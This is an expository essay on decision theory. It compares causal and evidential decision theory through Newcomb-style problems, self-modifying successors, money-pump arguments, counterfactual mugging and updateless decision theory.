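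CDT satisfies Desire Reflection whenever an act and a causal hypothesis K together determine the outcome. New information can then change an act's value only by changing the agent's credence in each K. A rational agent can't expect these credences to rise or fall on average, so the expected later value of each act equals its present value.

This proof does not rule out foreseeable regret. Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths, begins with a credence of 1/90 that he will press it. Pressing is worth −89 to him once he has decided to press, and 10 once he has decided not to. The average is (1/90) × (−89) + (89/90) × 10 = 8.9, which is what pressing was worth before he decided. So Johnny satisfies the equation even though he knows he will regret either decision. Arntzenius accepts that followers of CDT can't avoid regret here. His claim that CDT avoids regret therefore holds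 for Newcomb's problem but not for unstable problems.

Arntzenius also describes a case in which EDT's reversals cost money. Mary must bet on a baseball game that the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. The Yankees bet has an expected value of 70 cents, and the Red Sox bet −70 cents. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. EDT recommends the Red Sox after either announcement, because that bet pays more if she will win and costs less if she will lose. Mary therefore loses 70 cents a game on average.

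A follower of CDT bets on the Yankees and makes 70 cents a game, but Arntzenius has to assume that this bettor has no beliefs about which bet it will make. If it does have such beliefs, the problem is unstable for CDT as well. When it is sure it will bet on the Yankees and hears that it will lose, it should infer that the Red Sox will win, and switch. When it is sure it will bet on the Red Sox, the same announcement gives it a reason to switch to the Yankees.

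### The successor a follower of CDT would build

Suppose a program that follows CDT will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and a predictor with 90% accuracy will read its code tonight. This afternoon, the program can rewrite itself. The new code will influence the prediction, so under CDT a one-boxing successor is worth $900,000 and a two-boxing successor $101,000, the same figures that EDT gives for the two acts. The program would therefore pay up to $799,000 to become a one-boxer. If it could first rewrite itself only after the predictor had read its code, becoming a one-boxer would cost it $1,000.

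A program that expects many such problems has to write a rule for all of them. If a predictor will examine the new code, one-boxing is better by $799,000, as before. If a predictor bases its forecast on the old code, nothing the program writes now can change that forecast, so a successor that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more, whatever the program's credence that the box is full. The best successor by CDT's standard therefore takes one box when the forecast depends on the new code and both boxes otherwise. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the moment when a follower of CDT writes this code has a "magical significance" for the successor.

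A predictor who reads the old code might be clever enough to foresee the rewrite. Even then, the program has no causal reason to write a different rule, because its decision about the rewrite doesn't cause the prediction. The predictor foresees that the successor will take both boxes in this case, and so leaves the opaque box empty.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show the same thing happening in a prisoner's dilemma. A CDT agent that is about to be copied, and will then play against its copy, rewrites itself to cooperate because mutual cooperation yields 2 and mutual defection yields 1. If it is copied before it does this, each copy can still rewrite itself before they play, but neither does because each treats the other's decision as fixed. Copying changes what the agent can influence while leaving its desires the same.

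The successor's blind spot can cost it a lot of money. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has a copy of an agent's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher obtains the code but before the researcher decides. If the agent would rewrite itself to refuse, the researcher could work this out from the original code and would not release the virus.

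A follower of CDT doesn't make the change, because it takes the researcher's forecast as given, and once the virus is out, refusing costs $50 million more than paying. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent certain that the researcher expects it to pay would give up $49 million to stop anyone from installing the refusal. The successor has the same weakness, so letting a follower of CDT improve itself doesn't lead to a theory that one-boxes in general.

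### When inconsistency is a fault

Yudkowsky doesn't think that every wish to decide differently counts against an agent. In his Alphabetical Box problem, a superintelligence threatens to kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. An agent that could rewrite itself to choose this way should do so. Its wish to change doesn't show that considering consequences is a mistake, because the superintelligence punishes how the agent thinks, not what it chooses. Yudkowsky therefore counts such a wish against an agent only in fair problems, where the payoff depends solely on what the agent decides. He considers Newcomb's problem fair.

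A causal decision theorist can answer that an agent can consistently want to rewrite itself before the forecast and want both boxes afterwards. The agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at both times, but the two decisions have different effects, because resolving to take one box helps to fill the box only if the agent does so before the forecast.

Yudkowsky replies that people who resolved early to take one box end up with the same money as those who decide to do so on the spot. If the time of a decision makes no difference to what people get, they shouldn't have to pay to make it early. He recognises that causal decision theorists will object that the late deciders do nothing to bring about the million they receive. By his test, two decisions are the same if they have the same outcome, but a causal decision theorist also requires them to have the same effects.

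EDT fails this test too, in a problem Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. You drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One gives you an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other for vanilla. Everyone who got the chocolate soda later receives $1,000,000. Anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of the people who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda.

Under EDT, chocolate is worth $900,000 and vanilla $101,000 when you stand in front of the ice cream. But before you drink the soda, committing to either flavour is no evidence about which soda you will get, so committing to vanilla is worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate $500,000. A follower of EDT would therefore pay to bind itself against its own later choice, as a follower of CDT would in Newcomb's problem. The tickle defence can't prevent this, because nobody can notice the desire.

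Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box and one took both. All four settled on vanilla, though one first said chocolate. In both problems, the three who took one box made the choice it would be best to commit to in advance. Three people are too few to show how people generally reason, but their answers illustrate a way of choosing that agrees with neither theory.

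### Losing money over several choices

Followers of a theory can wish they were different without losing anything by it. But two problems that involve more than one decision seem to show that CDT's conflicts between earlier and later selves also lead to bad results. The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed one of them, Newcomb insurance. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* describes a version in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, you must bet on whether the forecast was accurate. Betting that it was accurate wins $25 if right and loses $75 if wrong, and betting that it was inaccurate wins $75 if right and loses $25 if wrong.

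| Plan | Forecast was one box | Forecast was two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

Since the predictor is almost always right, you will bet "accurate" at the second stage. A follower of CDT who foresees this may take one box if confident that the predictor forecast one box, and two boxes if confident that it forecast two. But whatever the forecast, taking one box and betting "accurate" pays $50 less than taking two boxes and betting "inaccurate", and taking two boxes and betting "accurate" pays $50 less than taking one box and betting "inaccurate". Two-boxers defend their choice in Newcomb's problem by saying that one should never choose an act that is sure to be worse than an available alternative. Ahmed argues that this principle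 should also apply to sequences of choices, in which case CDT violates it.

Schwarz denies that it applies, because at each stage you control only what you do at that stage, and your later choice is like another person's. Two players who defect in a prisoner's dilemma would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone. If you could settle both choices at once, you should not pick any plan that includes betting "accurate", because a better one would be available whatever the forecast was. Schwarz accepts that CDT's advice changes when two choices become one, and says it should, because the agent then controls more.

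When the choices come separately, Schwarz recommends taking one box and betting "accurate". EDT recommends the same plan, which nearly always pays $125 if the predictor is reliable. Someone who followed the supposedly better plan would usually lose $25. So Newcomb insurance challenges the usual argument for two-boxing without showing that followers of CDT end up poorer. Neal argues that only a predictor that simulated people's thoughts could create this problem, and that with such a predictor CDT leads to a sensible decision once the agent has dealt with any instability.

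Followers of CDT lose money on average in a problem from *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). A buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The seller can therefore expect whichever box the buyer takes to contain money a quarter of the time, so the purchase is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 to the buyer.

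CDT nevertheless recommends buying. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's credences that the seller forecast box 1, box 2 and no purchase. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 does with probability p₀ + p₁. These add to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. This is true whatever the buyer's credences are, so CDT still recommends buying even if the buyer deliberates in small steps until they settle.

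The seller can turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer predicts that it will buy a box on Tuesday and doesn't treat that purchase as a decision it is making now. It expects to lose $0.25 on the purchase, so it pays the $0.20, even though it would have lost nothing by turning down both offers.

The seller only needs to predict the buyer slightly better than chance if she adjusts the prize. Defenders of CDT can deny that anyone could predict a rational buyer, but people are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A buyer who could toss a coin that the seller can't predict would make money on average, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing it. The seller could also empty the boxes if she saw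 the buyer using a coin.

Another defence is that every theory gives different advice before and after something important happens. In Newcomb's problem, the agent loses its influence over the box's contents once the predictor has examined the agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this, but point out that nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her forecast on Sunday. The buyer judges the purchase differently on Tuesday only because that is when it decides whether to buy.

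They also consider some repairs. A cautious buyer might use several sets of probabilities and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. This buyer would buy nothing here and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Or the buyer might do on Tuesday whatever it would have committed to on Monday. That prevents the certain loss, because committing to buy nothing is better than paying $0.20. This second repair doesn't help a buyer who faces only Tuesday's offer and has no earlier decision to go back to.

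### Acting on an earlier plan

Deciding as an earlier self would have wanted goes furthest in a problem called counterfactual mugging. Somebody tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $100. On tails, they give you $10,000 if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Suppose they predict perfectly. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Once you know the coin landed heads, the $10,000 is no longer available and paying only costs you $100. EDT and CDT both recommend keeping your money, although before the toss, followers of either theory would have committed themselves to paying. Beforehand, being someone who pays is better whenever the prediction has a probability above 0.505 of being right.

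Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying. The agent compares policies, which are rules that assign an act to every observation it might make. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the credences it had before observing anything, then does what that policy assigns to what it has seen. The agent still knows that the coin landed heads, but it uses that fact only to find the act its policy assigns, not to re-evaluate the policy.

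Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure. Suppose the predictor puts in the million if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing it, would leave the $1,000, and is right 90% of the time. An agent that leaves the $1,000 when it sees the million, and takes both boxes when it doesn't, can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100. An agent that always takes both can expect $101,000. But anyone who can already see the million gets $1,000 more by taking both, so EDT recommends doing that, as CDT does. Arntzenius says that people who take only one box here do so "insanely" and that their wealth is no sign of good judgement.

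Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which EDT loses a lot of money because of how it uses observations. An investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the investor perfectly, sends a message asking for $100 million only when there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or when there is a scandal and the investor will refuse. The message explains all this. An investor that follows EDT and receives the message treats paying as proof that there is no scandal, so it pays $100 million to avoid the news of losing $150 million. An investor that always pays loses $100.2 million on average, and one that always refuses loses $0.6 million.

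| Choice | Gain as a policy, beforehand | Gain after the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging: pay rather than refuse | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Transparent boxes: take one rather than both | $799,100 | −$1,000 |
| Scandal message: refuse rather than pay | $99.6 million | −$50 million (according to EDT) |

To be updateless, an agent must evaluate policies from before the observation. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, prove that a CDT agent that has already updated on the past gets the same values whether it intervenes on its next act alone or on its whole future policy, so planning further ahead is not enough to make it updateless.

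Evaluating policies isn't enough in Retro Blackmail either. A CDT agent that chose among policies would refuse ordinary blackmail, because its policy influences whether anyone tries to blackmail it. But it would still pay a researcher who predicted its behavior from its original code, because it thinks its present policy can't influence that prediction. Dai's theory therefore has a second part, shared with functional decision theory, in which the agent treats its choice as fixing the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs.

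An updateless agent also needs to know which earlier viewpoint to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, undergoes a predictor's scan on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. One rule is to follow the plan the person would have committed to before their first decision. This rule recommends taking one box, because the first decision comes before the scan. Without the peppermint decision, the first decision would come after the scan, and the same rule would recommend taking both boxes. A causal decision theorist will find it hard to accept that a decision about a peppermint changes how many boxes the person should take.

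Starting from the agent's earliest credences removes the dependence on peppermints, but makes the choice depend on possibilities the agent has since ruled out. Suppose that, before meeting the coin-tosser, you had thought it equally likely that you would meet a rival who tosses a coin and, on tails, gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay the first tosser. Refusing is worth $5,000 if you meet the rival, and paying is worth $4,950 if you meet the first tosser, so the best policy is to refuse, even if you later learn that no rival exists. Defenders of updateless choice can accept this because refusing was the better policy given what you believed, but the advice then depends on credences that you now have good reason to consider mistaken.

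### Useful dispositions and rational choices

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a theory can be correct even if it implies that people should stop following it. In his example, a robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him, and the robber gives up. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational, even though it is good that he is in that state. Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should make themselves believe some other theory.

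A two-boxer can describe CDT this way. Becoming a one-boxer before the forecast, as Joyce advises, is then like taking the drug, in that it is rational but it doesn't follow that taking one box is rational. On this view, whether a disposition is useful and whether the choice it produces is rational are separate questions, and the wish to have been a one-boxer concerns only usefulness.

Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory defines a rational choice as one that comes from the best disposition. But finding the best disposition requires comparing the consequences of having different ones, which itself requires a decision theory. Suppose CDT is used to compare dispositions as of the time when people normally form them. The disposition to take one box is then best if the predictor examines the agent after that time. If the predictor instead relied on a record of the world from before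 the agent was born, the disposition to take both boxes does better by $1,000. Making the comparison with a theory that recommends one box in both cases would avoid this result, but that theory could guide the choice directly, so evaluating dispositions would add nothing.

An agent facing the boxes also needs a reason to act on the disposition to take only one. If the disposition forces the agent to do so, there is no choice left to evaluate. Otherwise, the agent can admit that the disposition was useful to have and still ask why it should give up $1,000 now. Timeless and functional decision theory are meant to supply a reason at the moment of choice, by having the agent treat the forecast as something its decision determines. An agent that accepts this doesn't need to commit in advance in Newcomb's problem. Whether it should accept this depends on logical counterfactuals, which these theories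 have yet to define.

Agreement between earlier and later selves is not enough to show that a theory is right. Yudkowsky points out that a follower of CDT who valued its own way of thinking above any sum of money would never want to rewrite itself, so it would be consistent and still leave with $1,000.
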